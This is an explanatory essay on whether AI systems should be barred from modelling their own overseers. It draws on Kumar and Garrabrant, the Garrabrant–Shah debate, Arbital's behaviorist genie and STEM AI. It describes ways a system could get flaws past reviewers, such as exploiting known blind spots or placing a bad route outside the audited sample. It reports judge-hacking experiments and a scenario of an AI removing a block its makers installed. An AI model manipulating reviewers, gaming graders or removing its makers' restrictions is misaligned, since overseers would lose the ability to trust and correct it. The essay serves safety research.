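# Should an AI System Be Denied a Model of Its Own Overseers While Keeping General Knowledge of People?

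## Knowledge of people in general and knowledge of one's overseers

In AI safety, a *human model* is any representation inside an AI system that lets it predict what people think, want or do. Some researchers have argued that advanced AI would be safer with no human models, or only crude ones, because a system that cannot predict people would struggle to deceive them. But this would make AI much less useful, since most useful work involves people in some way. A narrower proposal would let a system know how people behave in general but deny it a detailed model of the people who supervise it.

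An AI system can need detailed knowledge of people in general for a task that requires little knowledge of its overseers. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a system that designs the mass transit network of a new city. The system needs to know how many passengers to expect, how fast they walk to a stop and how long they take to board. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Transit Capacity and Quality of Service Manual* (2013), the time a vehicle spends loading and unloading is often the main factor in a line's speed and capacity. The system also needs some psychology. The manual notes that North Americans will wait for another vehicle rather than tolerate crush loading, and that passengers dislike watching a full bus go by but may accept it at special events, when they know the next one is close behind. Suppose that three city officials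 will review the finished design, and that one of them never reads the appendix on transfers. The system can design a network that serves passengers well without knowing this about the official.

Programs that do a limited version of this job already exist. In *AlphaTransit*, Poudel, Swaminathan and Li (2026) trained one to lay out 16 bus routes for the American city of Bloomington, using a road map and trip demand derived from census data. A traffic simulator scores each complete network. With 30% of trips assigned to buses, the program's routes served 54.6% of potential demand in simulation, against 42.8% for the city's existing routes. The comparison is a little unfair to the city, whose planners also care about equity and budgets, which the simulator does not score. Nothing in the program represents a reviewer. The planners' goals are expressed as seven weights in a scoring formula, which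 rewards coverage and penalizes waiting time, for example, and planners with other goals can set other weights.

### A scale of knowledge about people

Between boarding times and the habits of a reviewer lie several intermediate steps. The examples in the table are invented.

| Knowledge of | In the transport case | What it lets a system predict |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology | Walking speed; how high a step people can climb | What human bodies can do |
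| Population statistics | Trips per hour between two districts | How many people will do something, without saying who |
| General psychology, such as common biases | People cling to the first cost figure they see | Which way most people will err |
| Types of people | Night-shift nurses; retired riders; transport engineers | How a group departs from the average |
| One identified stranger | A commuter who will walk ten minutes to avoid a change | That person's choices, better than the group average would |
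| One's own overseer | An official who skips the appendix on transfers | Which designs will pass review, and which flaws will pass with them |

*General knowledge of people* covers everything down to types of people. It is physiological, statistical or psychological knowledge that holds for a population and identifies no individual. It is still a human model in the broad sense, since even a table of trips per hour predicts what people do. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that the designer in the transit case can hardly specify the task without modelling the riders somehow. General knowledge can also be very useful to a system dealing with people it has not encountered. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026; an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots) cites Centaur, a specialised model that improves predictions for participants outside its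 training data and for new experiments.

The last two rows call for a *particular model*, meaning a representation of one identified person that predicts that person better than a model of a typical member of the population would. Researchers who deliberately build such models call them digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a twin as something built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins made from rich personal data did not significantly improve on predictions from demographics alone. A system can therefore hold a lot of data about someone without having a particular model of them. Conversely, a type can be so narrow that it has only one member. In some countries, "chief transport engineers of cities with a single tram line" would identify one person without naming them.

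A stranger may become an overseer without changing her habits: once she joins the review panel, her judgement decides what happens to the system's work. Knowing her commute could help a journey planner serve her. *ChatPlanner* (2026), which concerns personalised transit routing, describes an earlier phone application that collected commuters' feedback during their trips and stored it to recommend better routes. Network design needs only aggregate data. How far down the table a system has to go therefore depends a good deal on its job. Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind made this point in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation edited by Bensinger (2021). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human breadth.) Shah proposed rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model humans, and held that the rating depends mostly on the task, more than on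 the source of the feedback that trains the system. Because the table instead sorts knowledge by whom it is about, a system could score high on Shah's scale without knowing anything about its reviewers.

### Who counts as an overseer

An *overseer* is a person, panel or AI grader whose judgement determines whether a system's work is accepted, or whether the system is corrected or stopped. An *overseer model* is a particular model of one of the system's own overseers. AI companies' documents already describe the overseer's role. The constitution of Anthropic's AI model Claude, as reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), tells Claude not to undermine the "legitimate principals" who may adjust, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems.

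An overseer can be a panel or another AI model as well as a single person. To predict a panel's verdict, a system would have to know each member's blind spots and who defers to whom. An AI grader's quirks stay the same from one output to the next, which should make them easier to learn than those of a person whose judgment varies with fatigue. If the grader is a copy of the system, the system could use its own reactions to predict the grader's, even if no one had given it a model of its overseer.

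A chat assistant's user is often also one of its overseers. The user accepts an answer or asks for another, and may rate it. If the developer trains on those ratings, the user's judgement shapes later versions of the model. This makes the narrow proposal awkward in the most common use of AI, because an assistant that helps someone write a difficult letter has to learn something about that person, who then judges the letter.

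Language models can learn about people at two stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly written by people, and so absorbs general psychology and a good deal about individuals who appear in print. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the answers; in constitutional AI, another AI model does much of the judging, against written principles. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes that oversight still ultimately rests on human judgement, and that the limits of people's thinking under time pressure contribute to errors which training then builds into the system. Ratings can therefore pass on information about how overseers judge even if the overseers never appear in the training data.

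### Four kinds of knowledge about an overseer

"Knowing one's overseer" covers several kinds of knowledge, which differ greatly in usefulness and danger. One kind is knowledge of what the overseers intend. The officials on the transport panel, for example, may want hospital staff to be able to get home after midnight and no district to lose its only bus. A system that doesn't know this may design a network that would work well in another city but doesn't do what these officials want. A system that does know it can predict what they would want if they fully understood a design, including in cases their instructions don't mention.

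Knowledge of how the officials judge is different. One official reads the cost table first and decides from that, while another trusts any claim that comes with a map. Knowing these habits helps predict approval even when the design is bad. *Thoughts on Human Models* draws nearly the same distinction, between people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, and the procedures by which they evaluate those preferences, such as what looks good to them in limited time. The obvious way to learn how someone judges is from their past verdicts. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), digital twins given each person's earlier ratings were better than more generic methods at predicting how effective that person would find a message.

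A system that learns people's intentions by watching them needs some account of how they go wrong, so developers can't easily give it the intentions while withholding the habits of judgement. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with Shah, explains that the simplest method assumes people pursue their goals optimally, which they do not, and that nobody knows the exact pattern of their mistakes well enough to write it into the system. If an official approves a route that cuts off the hospital, an observer can't tell whether the official wanted that or missed it without some idea of what this official tends to miss. Supplying the intentions as written weights, as in the bus program of Poudel and colleagues, avoids this difficulty but leaves out whatever the planners forgot to write down.

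Private facts that give leverage over an official, such as gambling debts or a pending job application with a bus manufacturer, are easier to classify. They help a system predict which threat or bribe would work, but they don't help it design a transport network. It is hard to think of a design task that needs them, although an assistant that manages the official's email will come across them in its ordinary work.

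The remaining kind of knowledge is about the overseers' procedure, such as how many votes a design needs, how long the review lasts, and what happens after a rejection. Much of this procedure belongs to the institution and would stay the same if all three officials were replaced. Applicants for building permits know the permit office's rules, and nobody objects. But a system could use some procedural knowledge to work out where to hide a fault. Suppose the panel picks four of the 16 routes at random and checks them in detail. A single bad route then has a three in four chance of escaping the detailed check. A system that knows which four the panel will pick can put the bad route among the other 12, where it will always escape that check.

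*Manipulation* here means changing what people believe or decide by exploiting their errors, fears or blind spots instead of giving them accurate and relevant reasons. An official who changes her mind because of correct passenger figures has not been manipulated. Putting the cost table on page one for an official who reads it first is not manipulation either, as long as the table is honest. Fitting an output to one recipient in this way is *tailoring*, and it becomes manipulative when it serves to get a flaw past that recipient. The safeguard is an *independent audit*, in which the output is checked by a reviewer it was not shaped to satisfy. The panel's approval is good evidence about the network only if the system was aiming for a good network rather than for approval, which is why overseer models in particular have drawn suspicion.

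### Origins of the debate

The worry about overseers is older than current language models. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned that a future AI system that models its programmers could choose actions for their effect on the programmers' minds, and so look safer than it is (MIRI, 2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, called the general remedy a "behaviorist genie". *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki that carried much of this early work, describes an AI that models minds only within an approved class of models. It suggests in passing that programmers might be a special case, where the AI could model some of their intentions in more detail, but never in enough detail to manipulate them. The idea dates from 2015 at the latest, since Yudkowsky (2015) refers to it in *Epistemic exclusion*. In February 2019 Ramana Kumar, of DeepMind and MIRI, and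 Scott Garrabrant, of MIRI, published their essay, and MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) repeated its call for the field to prioritise approaches that work well without human models. Garrabrant and Shah debated the question on 28 February 2021, with Eli Tyre as moderator, and Bensinger published the transcript on 4 August. In a comment on the transcript, one reader asked about a halfway design, such as a system that could model human social thinking only up to the age of five but could do physical tasks of any complexity.

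The field is split between three views of where the danger lies. The first is that the danger lies in models of the overseers, so a system can safely know a great deal about people as long as it cannot predict the particular people who judge it. The second is that any model of humans is dangerous, because nobody can reliably distinguish a system that models people from one that is working out how to manipulate them. The third is that the danger lies in poor oversight, and that systems should model their overseers well, because a system has to understand what its overseers want and learns about them anyway when they supervise how it reasons.

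## The case that the danger lies in modelling the overseers

No author seems to defend the first of the three views as a whole. Its strongest form combines Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits with other researchers' reasons for thinking that a system's own makers are especially exposed. All of these writers also worry about systems modelling people in general.

A system's programmers and users, unlike a commuter across town, can affect whether it achieves almost any goal it might have. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that this gives the system an incentive, by default, to influence them. A system that aims to improve itself does better if its programmers do not interfere. Even one that faithfully follows instructions is more likely to succeed when they are easy, so it has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests.

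The overseers are also few. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would let a system deceive that person by working out what they would have to see or hear to adopt a given belief. A system that could deceive all of society would be extremely dangerous, but one that could deceive only a handful of people might still trick its creators into deploying it too early. If so, modest skill at deception first becomes dangerous when the system can use it on its overseers.

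### Approval as evidence

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who are fairly but not fully confident in a system that designs transit networks. The developers run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on stranger data to see whether it copes. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should now trust the system with a real city depends partly on whether it used a model of humans. If it did not, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it did, the design may look good partly because the system used its model of what appeals to people. The developers can't easily tell which, because they are judging the design themselves and have no separate measure of how well it serves the city. How often bad designs mislead them will depend on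 how much easier it is to produce a bad design that looks good than to produce a good one.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. The exam mark of a student who learns the material reflects knowledge of the subject, but if the student practises on past papers instead, the mark reflects skill at passing that exam, and the higher it is, the weaker its connection with the subject. The analogy arguably fits the narrow proposal better than the wide one, since past papers teach a student about one set of examiners and not about people in general.

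The same is true of the argument's more formal version, which uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditing process, which makes the audit less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant object on this ground to human models of every kind (Garrabrant later gave a further reason for a wide ban), but their argument depends on information about the auditor. A system can learn a lot about people from boarding times and trip counts, and almost nothing about whether one official will read the appendix on transfers. And if the auditor were an AI grader, a system with no human model could spoil the audit by learning the grader's quirks.

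Some of the shared information is harmless. A system and an official who both understand transit will often agree because both are right. The damage comes from whatever they share beyond the facts about good design. One test is to imagine replacing the three officials with three equally competent people who have the same aims. If the system would then submit a different network, it had tailored its output to the original officials.

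Withholding a model of the overseers would not make the audit fully independent. When developers spot a flawed design, they reject it, alter the system and try again, and each round favours versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation". They expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that consults a human model as it works, because the latter acts far more often.

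### A worked example

A reviewer's approval can become much weaker evidence that a design is good if the system knows her blind spots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one design in ten is good, and that a reviewer passes 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 designs, she passes nine good ones and 18 bad ones, so a passed design has about a 33% chance of being good. If the system knows her blind spots and 80% of bad designs get past her, she passes 72 bad designs along with the nine good ones. The chance that a passed design is good then falls to about 11%, barely above the 10% chance without review.

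A second reviewer raises the probability to 0.36 if the system has not modelled her and her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If the system has modelled her too, she raises it only to 0.12.

General knowledge of people has a different effect. Suppose the system knows nothing about either reviewer but knows that people cling to the first cost figure they see, and that tricks exploiting such tendencies get bad designs past any given reviewer 40% of the time. A design that passes one reviewer then has a 0.20 probability of being good, and one that passes both has a 0.36 probability. The table adds a third reviewer, whom the system has never modelled individually.

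| What the system knows | After one reviewer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how people judge | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| The first reviewer's blind spots | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| The first two reviewers' blind spots | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| General weaknesses of human judgement | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Before any review, the odds that a design is good are 1 to 9. Each approval multiplies those odds by the rate at which the reviewer passes good designs divided by the rate at which she passes bad ones. Approval from a reviewer the AI has not modelled multiplies the odds by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), but approval from one it has modelled multiplies them by only 1.125 (0.9/0.8). General knowledge of people lowers the multiplier to 2.25 (0.9/0.4) for every reviewer.

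Knowledge of a particular reviewer nearly destroys the value of her review, but it fails against a second reviewer whom the system has not modelled. General knowledge of people does less damage to the first review but carries over to all the other reviewers. The two cases tie at 0.36 only because of the numbers chosen. If general knowledge got bad designs through 50% of the time, the probability after two reviews would be 0.26, which is worse than when the system knows one of the reviewers intimately. Developers can replace a reviewer whom the system knows too well, but a new human reviewer will still have human weaknesses.

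This is awkward for the first view, but its defenders can reasonably reply that general knowledge also improves the designs. If knowing how riders behave doubles the share of good designs to two in ten, a design approved by a single reviewer has a 0.36 probability of being good even with the 40% figure, slightly better than the 1/3 for a system that knows nothing about people. Knowing that an official skips the appendix doesn't help the system design anything better for riders. The share of good designs would have to rise to about three in ten to make up for the damage to one reviewer.

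The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is the jump from 20% to 80%, and trials of tailored persuasion give some evidence on how much a model of one person adds. The second is that reviewers make their mistakes independently. General knowledge of people probably undermines this, since a cost figure that misleads one reviewer will tend to mislead the next. At the extreme, every bad design that gets past the first reviewer also gets past the second. The probability after two reviewers is then 0.18, slightly lower than after one, because the second reviewer catches no more bad designs and still rejects some good ones.

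### How independent a second reviewer is

Experiments with AI graders offer real figures, since researchers can run a grader thousands of times and compare its verdicts with an answer key. The case nearest to the worked example comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). An automatic optimizer was rewriting another system's instructions to raise its scores, and noticed that one grader gave heavy weight to certain keywords. It wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of those words. The pass rate went from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the change was, in the paper's phrase, "semantically vacuous". (These percentages cover all explanations, while those in the example cover only bad designs.)

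A system can also learn to exploit a grader without noticing anything about it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small language models on school mathematics, rewarding answers that an AI grader accepted without seeing the answer key. In one pairing, the grader accepted about 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% late in training, while the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. A larger grader from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers, going from 16% to 47%, while the model's accuracy stayed flat. The wrong answers could be very plausible. The larger grader accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

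Nothing in these runs shows that the model represented its grader. The training reinforced whatever the grader accepted, with 64 answers per round, so it was outer-loop optimisation. In the first pairing, the grader's rate of accepting wrong answers took about 26 rounds to rise halfway from its starting level to 100%. Kumar and Garrabrant may well be right that a few rounds of debugging by hand exert little pressure, but automated training exerts a great deal. Denying a system an overseer model would therefore protect the audit only if the developers also kept the auditor's verdicts out of training.

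In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against a small grader eventually earned very high scores from it. When that grader did not reason before scoring, the same models' scores from a separate, much larger grader fell very low. As the first view predicts, the tricks worked on the grader used in training and failed on the other.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on those verdicts. The model came to approve 94% of its answers when only 20% were right. Its errors also became more convincing to graders in general, including those that had played no part in the training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 65% to 91% for the model itself, and usually by less for the other graders: from 48% to 57% for one from another company and from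 76% to 92% for a second. Even for a panel that accepted an answer only if all three of these graders agreed, the share rose from 44% to 55%. The setting was unfavourable because Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the gap between approval and accuracy shrank from about 74 percentage points to between 9 and 13.

In Zhou's experiments, requiring the grader to commit to its own answer before using the submitted one restored the check. The grader then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, whereas a grader told only to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9%. An official could do something similar by forecasting passenger numbers before opening the design. But the method is limited by the reviewer's own ability, and no official can work out a whole network alone.

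AI graders also share errors when no model has been trained to fool them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI graders carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on about 50 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The overlap seems to be growing, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

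*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlated errors. If two auditors each miss a fraction *p* of faults, the chance that a fault escapes both is *p*² when their errors are independent, and it rises linearly to *p* as the correlation goes from 0 to 1. With *p* at 20%, the chance is 4% for independent auditors, 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% for identical auditors. Adding more auditors of the same kind cannot reduce it below the share of faults that they all miss for the same reason, so adding one auditor of a different kind can help more than adding any number of the same kind. For the most important checks, the paper recommends a deterministic program over another AI model. In the transit case, this could be a traffic simulator, which gives the same passenger count wherever the cost table appears. Human reviewers may differ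 from one another more than AI models do, but these experiments do not test that.

### Keeping human models for the testers

Critch and Krueger apply the idea of an unmodelled reviewer to regulation. They suggest that an independent institution that tests AI systems for safety could keep precise models of how humans think to itself. It could use them to simulate people and see how a company's system behaves towards them. If the institution published the models, or others worked them out, companies could use them to game the tests, much like a student who knows the exam questions and skips the rest of the course. Critch and Krueger cite *Thoughts on Human Models* for this point, although their bibliography lists it under the wrong author. They raise the idea as a possible side effect of research on human cognition and do not develop it into a policy.

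The suggestion supports the first view in one respect, because the same model is useful to the tester and harmful when the test-taker has it. But Critch and Krueger would withhold precise human models in general, including models of people who oversee nothing, and would keep them from companies as well as AI systems. Keeping them from companies seems right, given Wang's results, because a company that knew the test could train a system to pass it without giving the system a model of the testers. The narrow proposal would not prevent this because it restricts only what the system knows. Critch and Krueger also don't think models of the public are safe. They point to social media platforms, which already model their users to design addictive features.

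### How close modelling is to manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system with a human model is more likely to go badly wrong by accident: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space here means all the ways of building an AGI system, and two designs are close if a minor bug could turn one into the other. Developers may accidentally build something close to the system they intended, so they should want all the nearby designs to be safe.

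Critch and Krueger give an example meant to show the value of modelling people, but it also shows why knowledge used to help someone might easily be used to deceive them. Alice, who runs a law firm, skims a long email from a company she wants as a client and misses the last line, which asks whether she would take it on. Her assistant Bob guesses what happened and tells her to read the email again. Bob has to know what Alice tends to overlook in order to help her, and an assistant with the same knowledge but different aims could put an unwelcome clause where she would miss it.

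In software, the change could be very small. A system that designs transit networks might estimate both the quality of each network and whether a particular official will approve it. It should rank networks by quality and use the approval estimate only to decide what needs explaining. If a bug makes it rank them by predicted approval, it will submit networks whose faults this official doesn't see. Without the approval estimate, a similar bug might rank networks by something irrelevant, such as the length of the report, and the official would probably notice the poor results. An overseer model is thus especially harmful when something breaks, because it can hide the failure from the person responsible for catching it.

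Small coding errors sometimes reverse what a system aims for. At OpenAI, a code change once flipped the sign of the reward while a language model was learning from human ratings. The model learned to write fluent text of the sort that OpenAI had told its raters to score lowest. The staff were asleep during the training, but they noticed the problem once it had finished because the output was obviously terrible.

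One commenter on the essay thought the claim about closeness in design space sounded like magical thinking. Suppose a data scientist at a police department notices that detectives waste a lot of time on crimes that never get solved, and wants to predict which crimes are solvable by fitting a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to the department's records. Should the department drop the project because the formula is too close to a system that tries to commit the perfect crime?

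The formula is a human model in the broad sense, since it predicts what detectives will achieve, but it is obviously not very close to being dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant could answer that their claim is about AGI systems, which can already plan and act. A regression only produces one number per crime, and no bug would give it the goals, plans and means of acting that would make it dangerous. Somebody would have to add them. In a system that already has all of these, a good model of the people checking its work may be the only part missing. This answer supports the claim for advanced systems, but Kumar and Garrabrant offer no way to measure the distance, so what counts as "very close" remains a matter of judgement.

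The objection gives only limited support to separating aggregate from particular knowledge. It shows that a model built on aggregate data can be harmless, but a regression on one named detective's cases would be a particular model, and it couldn't manipulate anyone either. The formula is safe mostly because it has no goals. A burglar, who has goals, could use it to choose crimes the department rarely solves. National figures would help too, though probably less, because they wouldn't reveal the weaknesses of the department that has to make the arrest. The example therefore fits somewhat better with distinguishing models by whose judgement they predict than by whether their data are aggregate or personal.

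A sceptical reply to the Arbital entry on the behaviorist genie makes two objections. Its author finds it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI but would be in trouble once it started thinking about people. Such a failure would suggest that something was deeply wrong with the system, which would probably cause harm in some other way. The author also doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. This second objection largely doesn't apply to the narrow proposal, since a transit designer loses little by not knowing its reviewers. The first still applies, because a system that would exploit its overseers if it could model them is already unsafe. Defenders of the first view can reply that developers may not know whether they have built such a system, and are more likely to find out from an audit the system couldn't prepare for.

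## The case for excluding every model of humans

A rule against overseer models is of little use unless someone can tell when a system has broken it. Scott Garrabrant's later case for a wide exclusion starts from this problem. He was arguing about human models in general, not the narrow proposal. But if he is right, a rule that allows models of people in general and forbids models of the system's own overseers probably draws the line in the wrong place, because an inspector couldn't tell whether a system had crossed it.

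### An argument from inspection

In the 2019 essay, two designs were close if a minor bug could turn one into the other. By the time of his conversation with Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant thought that another kind of closeness mattered more. Two kinds of thinking are close in this newer sense if someone looking inside the system can't tell which of them is going on. (He still believed that modelling people was close to manipulating them in the old sense too.)

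Suppose inspectors have tools for reading a system's internal workings. Thinking about physics and thinking about people have different subjects, and Garrabrant guessed that with 20 years of real effort researchers might learn to tell them apart, even in a superintelligent system. But thinking about people to help them has the same subject as thinking about people to manipulate them. For example, a system might put the cost table on page one because an official reads that page first. It has to predict how the official reads whether the table is honest or is there to distract from a bad route. An inspector would find the same prediction in both cases and would have to work out its purpose. Garrabrant saw "no hope" of doing this. Developers who want a boundary they can enforce therefore have to forbid all thinking about people, including the harmless kind.

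Schools ban phones from exam halls for much the same reason. Using a phone as a clock does no harm, but an invigilator at the back of the room can't see what is on the screen.

The argument works best against lines drawn by purpose. The narrow proposal draws its line by subject, between passengers and three particular officials. That looks more like the line between physics and people, which Garrabrant thought inspectors might learn to see. His argument defeats the narrow proposal only if a system's thoughts about one official look much like its thoughts about readers in general. This is plausible. For example, a system may know that people who read the cost table first tend to miss the transfers. If it then meets an official who reads the cost table first, the same thought applies to that official without having to change.

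Garrabrant had no working method even for the easier inspection. He pictured something like a check for mutual information between the system's internals and people. Calculating mutual information exactly is intractable, and the check would flag too much, since anything people have made carries some information about them. Donald Hobson, in the audience, suggested counting only the information that remains after allowing for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant thought that the right concept, perhaps a "logical mutual information", did not exist yet. His closest example came from credit scoring, where developers who don't want a model to use race can train a second network to predict applicants' race from the model's last layer, then adjust the model until the predictions fail. A check for thinking about humans would have to be much better than this method.

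Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task takes it close to manipulation. He also thought it plausible that nobody should build systems for such tasks. He disagreed more about how human models get into a system.

### How human models get in

Garrabrant complained that AI safety research had pushed the field towards human models. Some safety plans have a system learn what people want by interacting with them. Others resemble iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a method proposed by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In IDA, a person answers hard questions with help from the current model, a new model learns to give the same answers, and the cycle repeats. Shah replied that the task matters more than the training method. Developers could use IDA, he argued, to build a very capable physics system that knows little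 about people, whereas a system that sells things has to model its customers however it is trained.

Garrabrant answered that the people in IDA oversee the system as well as solve physics problems, and that their oversight brings "the richness of being human" into it even when the task does not. Shah restated the point, and both accepted his version at least provisionally. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, since a predicted orbit is right or wrong whoever checks it. *Process-level feedback*, which concerns how a system reached its result, must contain a good deal of information about people, because every standard of good reasoning we have depends partly on human judgement. Shah said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed that process-level feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made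 up, but would add only about 1% in sales or marketing.

These two guesses fit together if the feedback adds a fixed amount. Suppose, for illustration, that a physics system starts with one unit of information about people and a sales system with 900. Nine more units from feedback would multiply the first figure by ten and raise the second by 1%. Nine tenths of what the physics system then knew about people would come from its overseers' judgements of its reasoning. Much of that might apply to any competent physicist, but some would be specific to its overseers. So a developer who chose physics to avoid human models could end up with a system that knows little about people, and most of what it knows would be about how its overseers judge. Defenders of the narrow proposal should find this at least as worrying as Garrabrant does.

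Developers could reward only results. The system would then have to discover how to reason by a process like evolution, and might reason in ways that its developers can't follow. Garrabrant conceded that this could be the larger danger. He claimed only that the two risks differ in kind, that researchers should try to reduce both, and that the field was neglecting systems without human models. He gave a moderate probability to such systems being significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible one to their being enough to "save the world". These claims support research, but fall well short of justifying a ban on human models now.

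### The behaviorist genie

The behaviorist genie, an older design for such a system, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user (a "genie") and may model minds only in ways on an approved list. Arbital compares it to a psychologist of B. F. Skinner's school, from the days when scientists lost prestige by talking about people's inner mental lives. For the transport designer, a permitted model might represent a passenger as a destination, a walking speed and a willingness to wait. Because only listed models are allowed, the system's developers don't have to foresee every dangerous one.

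The exclusion covers strangers as well as overseers partly because a sufficiently detailed model of any person might itself be conscious and could suffer when run. Arbital calls this "mindcrime", and it is a separate worry from manipulation. The exclusion also covers AI minds. An AI that can't model them in detail may find it harder to improve itself, and is less open to influence from hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe that it might otherwise try to predict.

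Arbital outlines two designs. One is a cleanly built AI that may modify itself. Whenever a modelling problem threatens to become a problem about minds, this AI must notice and switch to a permitted model. It needs a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test must cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and every program it might add to itself, without loopholes, and still pass enough computations for the AI to do its work. The exclusion must also survive the AI's changes to itself. Above all, the design needs a reliable way to detect whenever the AI is modelling a human, including when it models something humans have partly affected.

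Most of a city contains information about people. Even a worn path across a park shows where they prefer to walk. Yudkowsky attributes the difficulty of excluding a subject to the connections between facts. He asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything else well but has no idea what is in one particular basement. Simple methods would probably lead it to construct something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose, because this would improve its other predictions. Similarly, a mathematical AI that must never learn whether 333 is prime might have to avoid adding up the digits, and it is unclear what it should do if asked to multiply 3 by 111. Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion may only have to be good enough. A transport designer that ignores the path in the park will predict pedestrians' movements slightly less well, which is probably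 acceptable.

A capable system might also remove the exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI notices the block and sees that its makers probably had good reasons for it. But it can't rule out that something hostile installed the block while posing as its makers, so it removes the block to be sure that it is serving the right people. The paper acknowledges that this is a single scenario, open to obvious objections. Still, an AI that is supposed to serve people and finds that it can't think about them would have a similar reason to investigate.

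Arbital's other design is an AI that does not modify itself. Its developers know every algorithm it runs and have shaped it to be bad at modelling people, so their main remaining job is to stop it from building human models elsewhere. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it, and never approve strategies for manipulating programmers. Arbital warns that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI tried to open a new area of human modelling every second. At that rate, if each check took a minute, 60 monitors would have to be working at all times.

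Neither design looks much like a modern language model, whose developers train it on human writing from the start and don't know what algorithms it has learned. Even a strict version may keep some model of its overseers. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces principles from a story by Yudkowsky, in which a civilisation plans an AI that it could build in an emergency. This AI must not model other minds in accurate detail, but it still has a crude model of its operators. It should also think about separate subjects separately, so that it doesn't reason about its operators while designing a molecular tool.

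### STEM AI

Developers could instead try to keep people out of the training material. Under a proposal called *STEM AI* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and use inspection tools to make sure that it reasons about nothing else. The main attraction, according to Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), is that a system without complex models of human behaviour would be far less able to trick people. Some programs already do narrow technical work in roughly this way. Garrabrant mentioned Go-playing programs, and Shah mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

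Hubinger points out that confining the model's own reasoning to science is not quite enough, because the model might create other models that reason about the outside world. Developers would also have to prevent it from running any optimisation of its own, or ensure that all such optimisation aims at a fixed standard and ignores the consequences of its output. Hubinger hopes that excluding human models would make both easier, since modelling an agent such as a human tends to make a model more agent-like.

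Shah said he would probably bet against training a system to do good scientific reasoning in general without learning from people, because learning from people is so much easier. He seems right so far, since the general-purpose models that now do advanced mathematics were first trained on human writing.

He also feared what would happen if somebody built a STEM AI and kept improving it. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people would be less risky without human models, because it would have to model people before it could successfully turn on them. But he was "way more scared" of STEM AI than of IDA if the system were arbitrarily smarter. If such a system has goals, it will probably seek more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there, learn about them very quickly, and could then turn on them. With IDA, developers could at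 least hope they had taught the system to try to help. Garrabrant did not really dispute this, and said he definitely didn't want to go without human models forever. He imagined using a system without them for a limited purpose, such as inventing a way to scan brains so that simulated people could take over the harder work.

A temporary system has to leave the world better placed to build the next one. STEM AI could produce enormous benefits, such as cures for major illnesses. But Hubinger says it is the only one of the 11 proposals that can't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on never modeling people, which alignment research requires. It could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without making that AI any safer. Concentrating on brain emulation, as in Garrabrant's example, might reduce the problem, though Hubinger is unsure how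 far this is possible.

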